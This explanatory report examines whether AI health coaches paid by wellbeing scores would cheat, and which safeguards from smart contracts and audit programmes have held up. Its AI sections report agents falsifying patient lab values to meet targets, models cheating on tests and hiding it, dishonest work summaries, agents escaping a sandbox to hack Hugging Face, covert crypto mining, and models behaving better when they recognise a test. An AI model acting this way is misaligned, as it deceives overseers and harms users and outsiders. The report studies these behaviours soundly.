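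Later evidence supports the general mechanism. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes a harmless example from a real product. OpenAI trained a model with a reward meant to give it a nerdy personality. The reward also unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, so the model mentioned them more often, and its answers were used to train later models. Several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins too often. Training agents on a slightly flawed wellbeing score could similarly spread a habit nobody intended.

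In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Outside testers now also check how released models treat their users. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, scores Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 17.0 per cent for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and 30.7 per cent for dark patterns (tricks that steer people against their own interests). Lower scores are better. The scores do not show whether training on users' approval caused the behaviour.

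### Agents with a target to meet

An AI coach might inflate survey scores if its instructions set a target for them, even if nobody had trained it on those scores. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put agents under this kind of pressure in 40 simulated workplaces, nearly half of them in health care. Each workplace had a task, some rules and a performance target.

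In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. Only 30 qualified, and another 25 had a lab result just above the limit. An agent running on the model Minimax-M2.7 treated the 25 results as data errors, without evidence, and replaced them with lower ones.

Each scenario had one version that ordered the agent to meet the target and another that only described what depended on meeting it. The second version is closer to a payment contract, which sets out what will earn money and leaves the rest to the agent. The table gives the share of runs in which agents intentionally broke the rules to meet the target, using figures from the study's 2026 revision.

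| Model | Target described | Target ordered | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| Minimax-M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 35.9% |
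| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

The order made little difference. In the 473 pairs of runs where both versions produced a result, agents broke the rules 34 per cent of the time with an order and 29 per cent without one.

When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, the models rated 247 of their 298 violations as unethical, so most of the violations did not come from ignorance of the rules. Telling a coach that falsification is wrong may therefore add little, because it can probably recognize that already.

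How often agents broke the rules depended heavily on the setting. In two scenarios, agents had to check whether experimental data passed certain statistical thresholds and then write a report. They broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs when the report was for a journal and in 4.5 per cent when it was for a grant renewal. An agent that behaves honestly in one programme may therefore behave dishonestly in a very similar one.

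Newer models were not reliably better either. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their 2025 predecessors. The rate rose from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0 per cent for Grok 4.1 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. It fell in five other families, but none by enough to rule out chance. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 scenarios, but a sample that small is consistent with a true failure rate of almost 9 per cent.

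These rates don't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Li and colleagues deliberately left loopholes in some scenarios, and AI judges scored the runs without human checks. But the trial recruiter could edit the records that determined its success, and a health coach could do the same if it ran on the system that stored its users' survey answers.

### Cheating on tests

Developers and outside evaluators test models to find out what they can do. Many models cheat on these tests, although they gain nothing from a high score. They probably learned to cheat in training, where high scores were rewarded.

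In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model cheated more than any publicly tested model before it and then tried to cover its tracks. METR wanted to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A payment proportional to that score could therefore have been about 24 times as large if cheating counted as success.

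METR could at least read a record of the model's actions. It had also found that earlier models cheated in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers that might raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face was an outsider, like the journalist whom Polymarket bettors pressed to change a story.

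OpenAI then built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48 per cent of the time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, according to OpenAI. The company cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise that they are being tested.

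Independent results from December 2026 also show low rates for some of the newest models. Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The share of runs with cheating ranged widely:

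| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post about an unfinished benchmark, reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, although Gray Swan's rates for the two are identical. In one environment designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when a line in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

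These findings come from a couple of days' work and are, according to the post, very tentative. If they hold up, a payer who tried out an AI coach in an obvious test would see its best behaviour, but its users might not.

Direct instructions can also reduce cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, using three versions of the prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. A strict prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. However, four models showed signs of cheating more under the strict prompt, and some of the remaining cheating was less obvious. Two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs, respectively,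 so a low published rate may mean only that nobody looked closely.

Anthropic found a smaller effect with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the model's system card, the model cheated on impossible coding problems 37.5 per cent of the time, and 20.0 per cent of the time when told not to. Those rates were lower than for any previous model in the comparison.

An AI health coach that summarised its own sessions would supply some of the data used to judge it, so it also matters whether models admit failure. Anthropic asked its models to summarise coding sessions in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 6.0 per cent for Mythos 5, according to a Digital Applied blog post (2026). Even a coach that misreported only 5 per cent of its failures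 would bias the record in its operator's favour.

Evidence from everyday use is much weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 87 of them as cases of faking a metric and 45 as cases of tampering with a test. Nobody has verified the reports, and the number of tasks agents completed without trouble is unknown, so the counts can't be turned into rates.

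### Agents that can attack the contract itself

An agent could also take the money without tampering with the survey, by exploiting a flaw in the smart contract. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a benchmark of how well AI agents can exploit such flaws, using simulations where no real money moves.

Anthropic built its benchmark, SCONE-bench, around smart contracts partly because each simulated theft has a dollar value. The benchmark originally covered 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, on Schneier on Security, reports that three models together took a simulated $4.6 million from the contracts attacked after the models' training data ended.

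The latest update, from May 2026, uses 12 contracts that attackers exploited earlier that year. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 when allowed eight attempts at each. It took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next best model. One of the 12 was evidently the pool in the Makina flash-loan attack, which no other model exploited.

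Simulated revenue from exploits had been doubling about every three weeks across Anthropic's recent models. That growth can't continue on this set of contracts because Mythos Preview has already exploited every one. The dollar total also depends heavily on how much money the largest contracts happened to hold.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm from 117 serious flaws in smart contracts. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent at exploiting the flaws, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents were worse at finding and repairing flaws. In the figures published at launch, which differ slightly from the current ones, the best model found 45.6 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 41.5 per cent (The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*).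 OpenAI suggests that attacking is easier for agents because the goal is explicit and they can keep trying until the money is gone.

The exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate, because the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the benchmark and found at least four flaws labelled highly severe that nobody could exploit in practice. Agents in both benchmarks were also following instructions to attack, so the results measure their ability to attack, not their inclination to. The same ability can help an honest developer check a contract before anyone puts money in it.

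An agent that held a crypto wallet might have its own reason to attack. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that money helps with almost any goal, so an agent may seek it even if its developers never told it to. They report that Alibaba researchers found one of their own agents mining cryptocurrency through hidden network connections without being told to.

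Marino and Juels worry mainly that blockchains make an agent's harmful behaviour hard to stop. No bank can freeze an ordinary crypto account, the network doesn't normally reverse payments, and an account's address doesn't reveal who controls it. A harmful contract may keep running after its creator has shut down. One of the harms they fear is oracle manipulation, and a payer who lost money this way might not be able to find anyone to sue.

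Marino and Juels also acknowledge some limits to their argument. Exchanges can check their customers' identities, the issuers of some dollar-tracking tokens can freeze them, and networks have occasionally reversed transactions, as Cronos did after the Tectonic attack. They propose testing agents before giving them access to a wallet, capping their spending, and requiring a human signature for some payments. Their paper argues mostly from how blockchains work, and two of its three opening examples are an agent's accidental overpayment and a theft from an agent. It makes a good case for caution but does not establish that paying an agent in cryptocurrency would lead it to cheat.

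### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments paid an AI agent or its operator according to a wellbeing measure that the agent could influence. Their cheating rates therefore don't measure how easy it is to fake a gain compared with producing a real one, which is the figure that matters most in the health coach model. An AI agent that never edits a record might still be very good at cheering people up before a survey.

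Tests of a single model under a fixed prompt also can't show how the operator's choice of model affects cheating. Gray Swan's results range from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent, so an operator that cared about honesty could choose a model that rarely cheats. But an operator that tried several coaches and kept the one with the best survey scores might end up with the one that cheated most, without having asked any of them to cheat.

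Williams and colleagues also trained their models on conversations of only one or two turns, while the health coach would talk to the same people for six months. The coach would have more chances to learn what influences each user, but users would also have more time to notice that the advice isn't working.

A direct experiment could randomly assign people to two versions of an AI coach, one whose operator earns a flat fee and one whose operator earns more when weekly satisfaction scores rise. Outside researchers would measure outcomes that neither operator was paid for, such as sleep or days off work, much as the researchers in Rwanda weighed and measured children. If the weekly scores rose much more under the performance-based contract but the outside measurements stayed the same, falsification would be the likely explanation.

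Such an experiment would expose some people to a coach with an incentive to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues said they didn't use real users because of cost and possible ethical problems. A trial with depressed patients would raise harder ethical questions than one about booking flights.

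## Which safeguards have held up in smart contracts?

A smart contract responds to corrupted data the same way whether a person or an AI agent corrupted it, so the protections developers built against human thieves also matter for a wellbeing contract. Developers have tried most of these protections with real money, and nearly all of the protections have failed at least once.

### Taking the middle of many reports

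Suppose five reporters give a token's price as $99, $100, $100, $101 and $50,000. The average is $10,080, but the median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is $100. Somebody would have to corrupt three of the five reporters to push the median outside the range of the honest reports.

Oracle networks such as Chainlink combine price reports from separate companies, which fetch the price from outside the blockchain. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026) explain in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* that Chainlink's reporters send a new price whenever it has moved by more than a set amount or a set time has passed. This is convenient for developers but costs more than letting users fetch a price when they need one, as the rival network Pyth does.

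A median protects against one false report only if there are at least three reports. In June 2019 Synthetix, a DeFi service whose tokens track currencies and commodities, took the price of the South Korean won from several commercial suppliers and discarded any report far from the others. One supplier began to report a price 1,000 times too high. An unnoticed outage had already left only one other supplier, so the software had no way to identify the wrong price and averaged the two. A trading bot made over $1 billion in paper profits in less than an hour. Synthetix stopped the price updates, and the bot's owner agreed to reverse the trades for a bounty. The error was in Synthetix's own price service, although some accounts blame Chainlink.

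A median can't correct a mistake that most of the reporters share. Chainlink's network published a wrong price for silver the following February. Synthetix's *Update on XAG pricing incident* attributes this to human error, and a later Synthetix document indicates that silver and gold had been mixed up in the feed.

Chainlink's *KRW / USD*, the page for its current won feed, lists the companies that report prices and the minimum number of responses. If the network published nothing when too few companies responded, this minimum would prevent a repeat of the 2019 incident, because the contract would have an old price instead of a false one.

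The health coach's payer could hire five survey firms and use the median of their results. That would protect against a bribe to one or two firms, but if the coach had influenced its users, all five would collect the same inflated answers. The payer could instead use the median of the users' own answers, which a few fake users would barely change. But if the median is 6, raising the 300 unhappiest users from 2 to 5 would leave it at 6, and the operator would earn nothing for helping them.

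### Averaging over time

A contract can also use a time-weighted average price. If a price is ten times too high for one minute in sixty, the hourly average is

(59 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 60 = 1.15

times the true price, an error of 15 per cent. This is a good defence against flash loans, because a price that lasts for only part of a transaction has almost no weight in the average. A longer or larger distortion has more:

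| Length of the distortion | Hourly average if the price is 10 times too high | Hourly average if it is 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.15 times the true price | 2.65 times |
| 10 minutes | 2.5 times | 17.5 times |
| 30 minutes | 5.5 times | 50.5 times |

Holding a false price for half an hour is expensive in a busy market but can be cheap in a thinly traded one. Stealing from Tectonic became profitable once the reported price of its token was more than five times the true price. Even with an hourly average, ten minutes at 100 times the true price would have been enough to make the theft profitable. With a 24-hour average, the attacker would have had to hold the price at that level for about an hour.

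A longer average takes longer to reflect real price changes. Suppose a token falls from $100 to $50 and stays there. Six minutes later, the hourly average is still $95. Without any manipulation, the safeguard itself would then cause a service that lends 80 per cent of the reported value to lend $76 against a token worth $50.

*Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off and proposes using the median over time instead. If the contract records a price every minute, a false price has to last for more than half the window to control the median. However, an ordinary median requires the contract to store every price, and reading it takes about three times as much computing work as reading an average. The paper's method estimates the median without storing every price. On past prices from crypto exchanges, its average error was 15.3 per cent smaller than that of a time-weighted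 average, and its delay was 49.3 per cent shorter.

Neither method would protect the health coach's payer much, because the coach can flatter its users every week for six months and so inflate every reading.

### Refusing sudden jumps

After its two pricing errors, Synthetix considered a rule similar to a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a sharp fall. Under the proposal, *SIP-65*, the contract would block a trade if the price had changed by more than a set limit since the previous trade. It would also suspend the token until the group in charge of the service had investigated.

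In *SecPLF*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a similar rule for lending services, with the limit set at the smallest distortion that would make an attack profitable. By the earlier formula, that is a fivefold rise for a service that lends 20 per cent of the reported value, but only a 25 per cent rise for one that lends 80 per cent. Crypto prices sometimes rise by 25 per cent without any manipulation, so the second service would suspend honest lending more often. They tested the design against three years of market prices, which can show how often ordinary price changes would exceed the limit but not how attackers would adapt to it.

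A jump limit would probably have stopped the theft from Bonzo, where the price rose by a factor of a trillion in one message. Small steps are harder to catch. If a contract accepts rises of up to 10 per cent per update, 17 updates can multiply a price by five. The limit therefore has to apply to the total change over a period as well as to each update.

Suspension also causes problems when the price is real. A lending service needs to sell collateral quickly in a crash, which is when a jump limit is most likely to stop it. Somebody then has to decide whether to restart, so the contract is no longer fully automatic.

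Xiong and colleagues combined averaging over time, an adjustable circuit breaker and several other protections. In their simulations, this cut the price error that an attack caused from 55.56 per cent to less than 5 per cent. They wrote the simulated attacks themselves, so the figure is weak evidence about attackers who know the defences and try to get round them.

A jump limit suits a slow-moving wellbeing score, but the rise in the health coach's contract is only 0.4 points over 26 weeks, or about 0.015 points a week. A limit strict enough to block a false rise at that rate would also block a real one.

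### Limiting what a weak feed can release

The protections above are meant to keep the number accurate. An exposure limit instead caps how much money depends on the number, in case it is false. An attack is profitable when sR > C, and the limit lowers R, the amount that the contract can release.

In August 2026, before the attack, users had pledged enough of Tectonic's token to support about $5,200 of loans. If Tectonic had capped total loans against the token at $50,000, honest borrowers would have had room for nearly ten times that amount. The attacker used $1.4 million to push up the price, but under the cap could have borrowed at most $50,000 against the inflated tokens. The cap would also have limited borrowing if the price had been forged.

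The cap has to apply to the money lent, not to the number of tokens pledged. If a service accepts up to 50,000 tokens at $1 each and lends 20 per cent of their value, it expects to lend no more than $10,000. If the reported price rises a thousandfold, the same tokens support loans of $10 million. The cap must also cover all borrowers together, because one person can open many accounts.

The strictest limit is to stop using the feed. Synthetix did this after someone apparently manipulated another token, MKR, on the exchange Uniswap in late 2019. It removed the affected trading pairs after a proven case of manipulation. The Block's *A post-mortem* (2020) reports that a trader accused Synthetix of reacting too slowly and put the losses at $2.5 million.

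It is hard to identify thefts that exposure limits have prevented, because a thief who sees that little money is available goes elsewhere. The case for these limits is mostly arithmetic, since a thief cannot take more than the limit allows. The limits also restrict honest users. If a payer capped the health coach's payment at $10,000, a false score could not cost the payer more than that, but the operator would also earn nothing for real improvement beyond 0.2 points.

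### Leaving time to object

A contract can also leave time for objections before it pays, as UMA's optimistic oracle does for Polymarket. The wait seems to catch many simple mistakes there, especially answers proposed too early.

Allowing time for objections doesn't help if the people who decide the dispute get it wrong. People challenged the false answer about Ukraine's mineral deal in time, but the token holders voted for it anyway. Liu and colleagues point out that in such a system the winning vote defines the correct answer, so there is nothing left to appeal to. A scandal may lower the price of the voters' tokens, but that loss isn't tied to what they gained from the false answer and doesn't compensate the people they cheated.

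Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong deposit a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could take tokens from the voters responsible and give them to the people who lost money. The system would accept a dispute only if voters had enough at risk to make a false verdict unprofitable, and it would pay them for checking the evidence. In a simulation using past Polymarket disputes, that payment was no more than about $120 for 99 per cent of the accepted markets under the main assumptions, and stayed below $500 even when checking was expensive. The design still depends on finding a reviewer whom everybody trusts.

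A dispute costs money by tying up funds, as in the stalled bet on peace with Iran that Dina describes. If the funds could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, their owners would lose about $55,000 for every $100 million tied up for four days.

Holding the health coach's $20,000 for another three months would cost only $250 in interest, and a payer could use the time to interview users again. A delay is probably the easiest DeFi protection to adapt to wellbeing, but it achieves nothing unless somebody has a reason to use the extra time.

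### Stopping and reversing the payment

When attackers took $120.4 million from Tectonic, the operators of the Cronos blockchain stopped the network and restored it to its state before the attack. The Block reports that this reversed about $111.2 million, or 92 per cent of the loans. TRM Labs had earlier calculated about the same percentage from its lower estimate of the loss. This recovery, the largest among the price attacks described here, relied on people rather than on the contract.

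Validators are the operators who add blocks of transactions to a blockchain. To roll a chain back, they all have to discard the same blocks and restart from the same point. Cronos allows at most 100 validators, few enough to agree quickly. Crypto.com, the exchange that launched Cronos, controls many of them, according to White in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*. Rolling back a blockchain with thousands of independent validators would be much harder.

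Cronos seems to have halted nearly two hours after the last block before the attack. According to Cronos's later account, the team identified the attack after about 36 minutes, and the rollback discarded 1 hour 54 minutes of history. TRM had written that the halt came within minutes. About $9.19 million moved to other blockchains before the halt. A rollback on Cronos can't change Ethereum's records, and TRM traced some of the money there.

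The rollback also cancelled every other transaction in those two hours. Anyone who had sold and delivered something for Cronos's currency lost the payment. Exchanges that had accepted deposits from Cronos had to reconcile their records with a transaction history that no longer included them. Cronos called it "a hard decision" and argued that restarting without a rollback would have left the attacker in control of the borrowed assets.

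After a $3.9 million theft in December 2025, the team behind the Flow blockchain planned a rollback but dropped the idea when its partners objected. After the $292 million KelpDAO theft in April 2026, a security council on the Arbitrum network froze about $75 million without affecting anyone else's transactions. According to TRM, the thieves later converted about $175 million of the rest into bitcoin.

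A group that can cancel a theft can also cancel an honest payment. White reports that some people criticised the Cronos halt because users choose a blockchain partly so that nobody can rewrite its history. If the health coach's operator had earned its money fairly, it would want protection against a payer with influence over the validators.

Slow detection is a bigger obstacle for a wellbeing contract. An auditor might discover a false survey months after the payment, and no network would erase months of everybody's transactions to recover $20,000. The payer would do better to keep the money in the contract until the checking period had ended.

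### Asking an AI to judge

Token holders may have bets on the questions they decide, so researchers have considered letting an AI model, which has no bets, give the first answer. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* works out what this could achieve. The company plans to develop such an oracle, so it has an interest in a favourable result, but anyone can check the mathematics.

In Gensyn's model, the AI answers a question and is wrong with probability ε. Token holders can overturn its answer if at least a share α of the votes goes against it. One attacker controls some of the votes, and all the other voters are honest. There are two cases:

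- **The AI is right**, with probability 1 − ε. The attacker has to overturn a correct answer, which takes a share α of the votes.
- **The AI is wrong**, with probability ε. The attacker only has to stop the honest voters from reaching α, which takes a share of about 1 − α.

Gensyn treats an attack as easier when it takes fewer votes. It subtracts the required share from 1, multiplies the result by the probability of that case, and defines vulnerability as the larger of the two products:

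max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}.

Requiring a larger share of votes to overturn an AI's answer makes correct answers harder to overturn but wrong answers easier to protect. If the AI's error rate is ε, the best threshold is α = 1 − ε, which makes the two risks equal and leaves a vulnerability of ε(1 − ε). For an AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, overturning an answer should take 95 per cent of the votes, and the vulnerability is 4.75 per cent.

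This result holds only if the AI's answer doesn't depend on who has bet what. If bettors can influence the first answer, an attacker may be able to make it wrong whenever that helps. The designer then has to prepare for any value of ε from 0 to 1, and the worst-case vulnerability is the larger of α and 1 − α. Setting α to one half minimizes this vulnerability, at one half.

Most of the improvement comes from the higher threshold. Under a simple-majority vote, an independent AI with a 5 per cent error rate would still have a vulnerability of 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5 per cent. Independence matters because it makes a higher threshold reasonable.

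The 4.75 per cent is not the chance that a market will pay out wrongly. With a 95 per cent threshold, anyone with slightly more than 5 per cent of the votes can protect a wrong answer. UMA's five largest wallets held an average of about 9 per cent in October 2025. If a holder of that size stood to gain from every mistake the AI made, none of those mistakes would be corrected, and 5 per cent of markets would pay the wrong people.

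The 5 per cent error rate is only an example, and published tests of AI judges have mostly found higher rates. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes the company's test on 1,660 settled Polymarket bets, each with more than $100,000 of trading. OpenAI's model GPT-4o answered 89.3 per cent correctly, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. At the resulting error rate of 10.7 per cent, Gensyn's formula gives a vulnerability of about 9.6 per cent. The survey also reports that an AI judge built by UMA was 75 per cent accurate, with some of its errors caused by answering too early, and that the answers people propose to UMA were 98.2 per cent accurate.

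Several AI judges, like the reporters behind the silver price, offer little protection if they share the same mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tested three models on 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Each was right about 82 per cent of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent, but it reached only 83 per cent because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to 76 per cent because some switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had stated confidently.

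Agreement between the models was still a useful signal. On the 47 per cent of questions where all three agreed and were most confident, they were right 97.87 per cent of the time. An oracle could settle those questions automatically and send the rest to people, but the rest would be the hard cases, which people often disagree about too.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) covers only disputes. On 259 disputed Polymarket questions, the best model gave the same answer as UMA's voters 89.58 per cent of the time. This measures agreement with the voters, who have sometimes been wrong, so a perfect judge would score less than 100 per cent.

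All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. More importantly, none of the tests included anyone trying to deceive the judge. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) warns that people with money at stake may publish misleading evidence or hide instructions to the AI in documents it will read. It recommends testing AI judges on fabricated and conflicting sources. Gensyn suggests fixing the model and its instructions before betting opens. This prevents anyone from changing the judge, but they could still tamper with the evidence. For example, a judge that relied on the Paris weather station would still have accepted its reading. Gensyn leaves the problem of corrupted sources to later work.

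Gensyn also recommends measuring a judge's errors on questions with known answers. Prediction markets have thousands of these questions, but no comparable set exists for whether a coach improved somebody's life. Without one, nobody can calculate ε for a judge of wellbeing, or the right threshold, which depends on ε.

### What a clean record is worth

A safeguard may have no known failures because it works, or because attackers would have earned too little by breaking it. Tectonic's years without trouble did not show what would happen once somebody tried to exploit its token. Similarly, a small pilot of the health coach's contract would not show what would happen with a large one.

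Networks of many reporters have the best record by this standard, because a great deal of money has depended on them. Estimates of the money that depends on Chainlink range from nearly $100 billion to more than $200 billion. But that total covers many separate feeds, and a feed for an obscure token may never have faced a serious attack.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Known failures and limits |
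|---|---|---|
| Median of many reporters | Years of use with very large sums at stake | Synthetix in 2019, when only two sources were left; the silver error in 2020; any mistake that most reporters share |
| Average over time | Wide use; simple arithmetic shows that brief distortions count for little | Long or very large distortions, especially in thin markets; slow to register real changes |
| Jump limit | Tests on past prices and in simulations | Gradual manipulation; may block honest transactions in a crash |
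| Exposure limit | Arithmetic; works however the attacker corrupts the feed | Few documented tests; useless if it caps tokens instead of money; restricts honest users |
| Time to object | Catches many premature answers on Polymarket | The vote on Ukraine's mineral deal; needs somebody to check and an honest judge |
| Halt and rollback | Reversed about 92 per cent of the Tectonic loans | Could not reach $9.19 million on other blockchains; cancelled everyone's transactions; needs a small group able to act together |
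| AI judge | 75 to 89 per cent correct on settled markets; about 98 per cent where several models confidently agreed | Shared errors; no published test here against deliberate deception; no known error rate for wellbeing |

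## Which checks have held up in programmes that pay for human outcomes?

Most smart-contract safeguards act on a figure that somebody has already reported. They can compare it with other reports, or delay or cap the payment, but they can't be used to inspect a factory or a school. Programmes that reward or punish people for clean air, attendance and learning have had to inspect such places, and researchers have tested some of their checks in randomised experiments.

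### Auditors whom the factory could not choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. Auditors could already lose their licence for dishonesty, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but neither rule had kept the audits honest.

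With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit.
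- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants over the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but the rechecks found 59 per cent over it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the rechecks found only 19 per cent.

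Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment, describes this as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants, but the paper found a clear effect only for water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

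The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where a bad reading was likely to have serious consequences.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost to plants, auditors and the regulator at about $1,300 per plant, and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive because the calculation rests on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

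The experiment tested the four parts only together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak without the others. If auditors were paid more but never rechecked, they could take the extra money without reporting more accurately. Even with rechecks, an auditor who still needed factories to hire them would gain from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. But it began at the same time for all of those plants, so something else could have caused the jump.

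The health coach's payer could copy much of this by assigning survey firms at random, paying them a fixed fee and having a second firm re-interview 200 of the 1,000 users without notice. At $20 an interview, the second round would cost $4,000, a fifth of the $20,000 payment. These repeat interviews would expose a firm that invented or altered answers, but not a coach that had influenced its users.

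### What India kept of the Gujarat system

Gujarat's regulator approved changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations and supported this one, lists the changes as random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. The accuracy bonus isn't on the list. J-PAL reports that software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can choose who inspects whom.

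No published study appears to have repeated the comparison since. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. The experiment lasted two years, which left little time for such collusion to develop.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental audits, dated 29 August. They require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. An agency must monitor the auditors' performance, though its listed duties do not include repeating a random sample of their readings. The rules also let auditors accept audits assigned by companies, so an auditor who hopes for private work from a company it inspects could still face some of the old conflict of interest.

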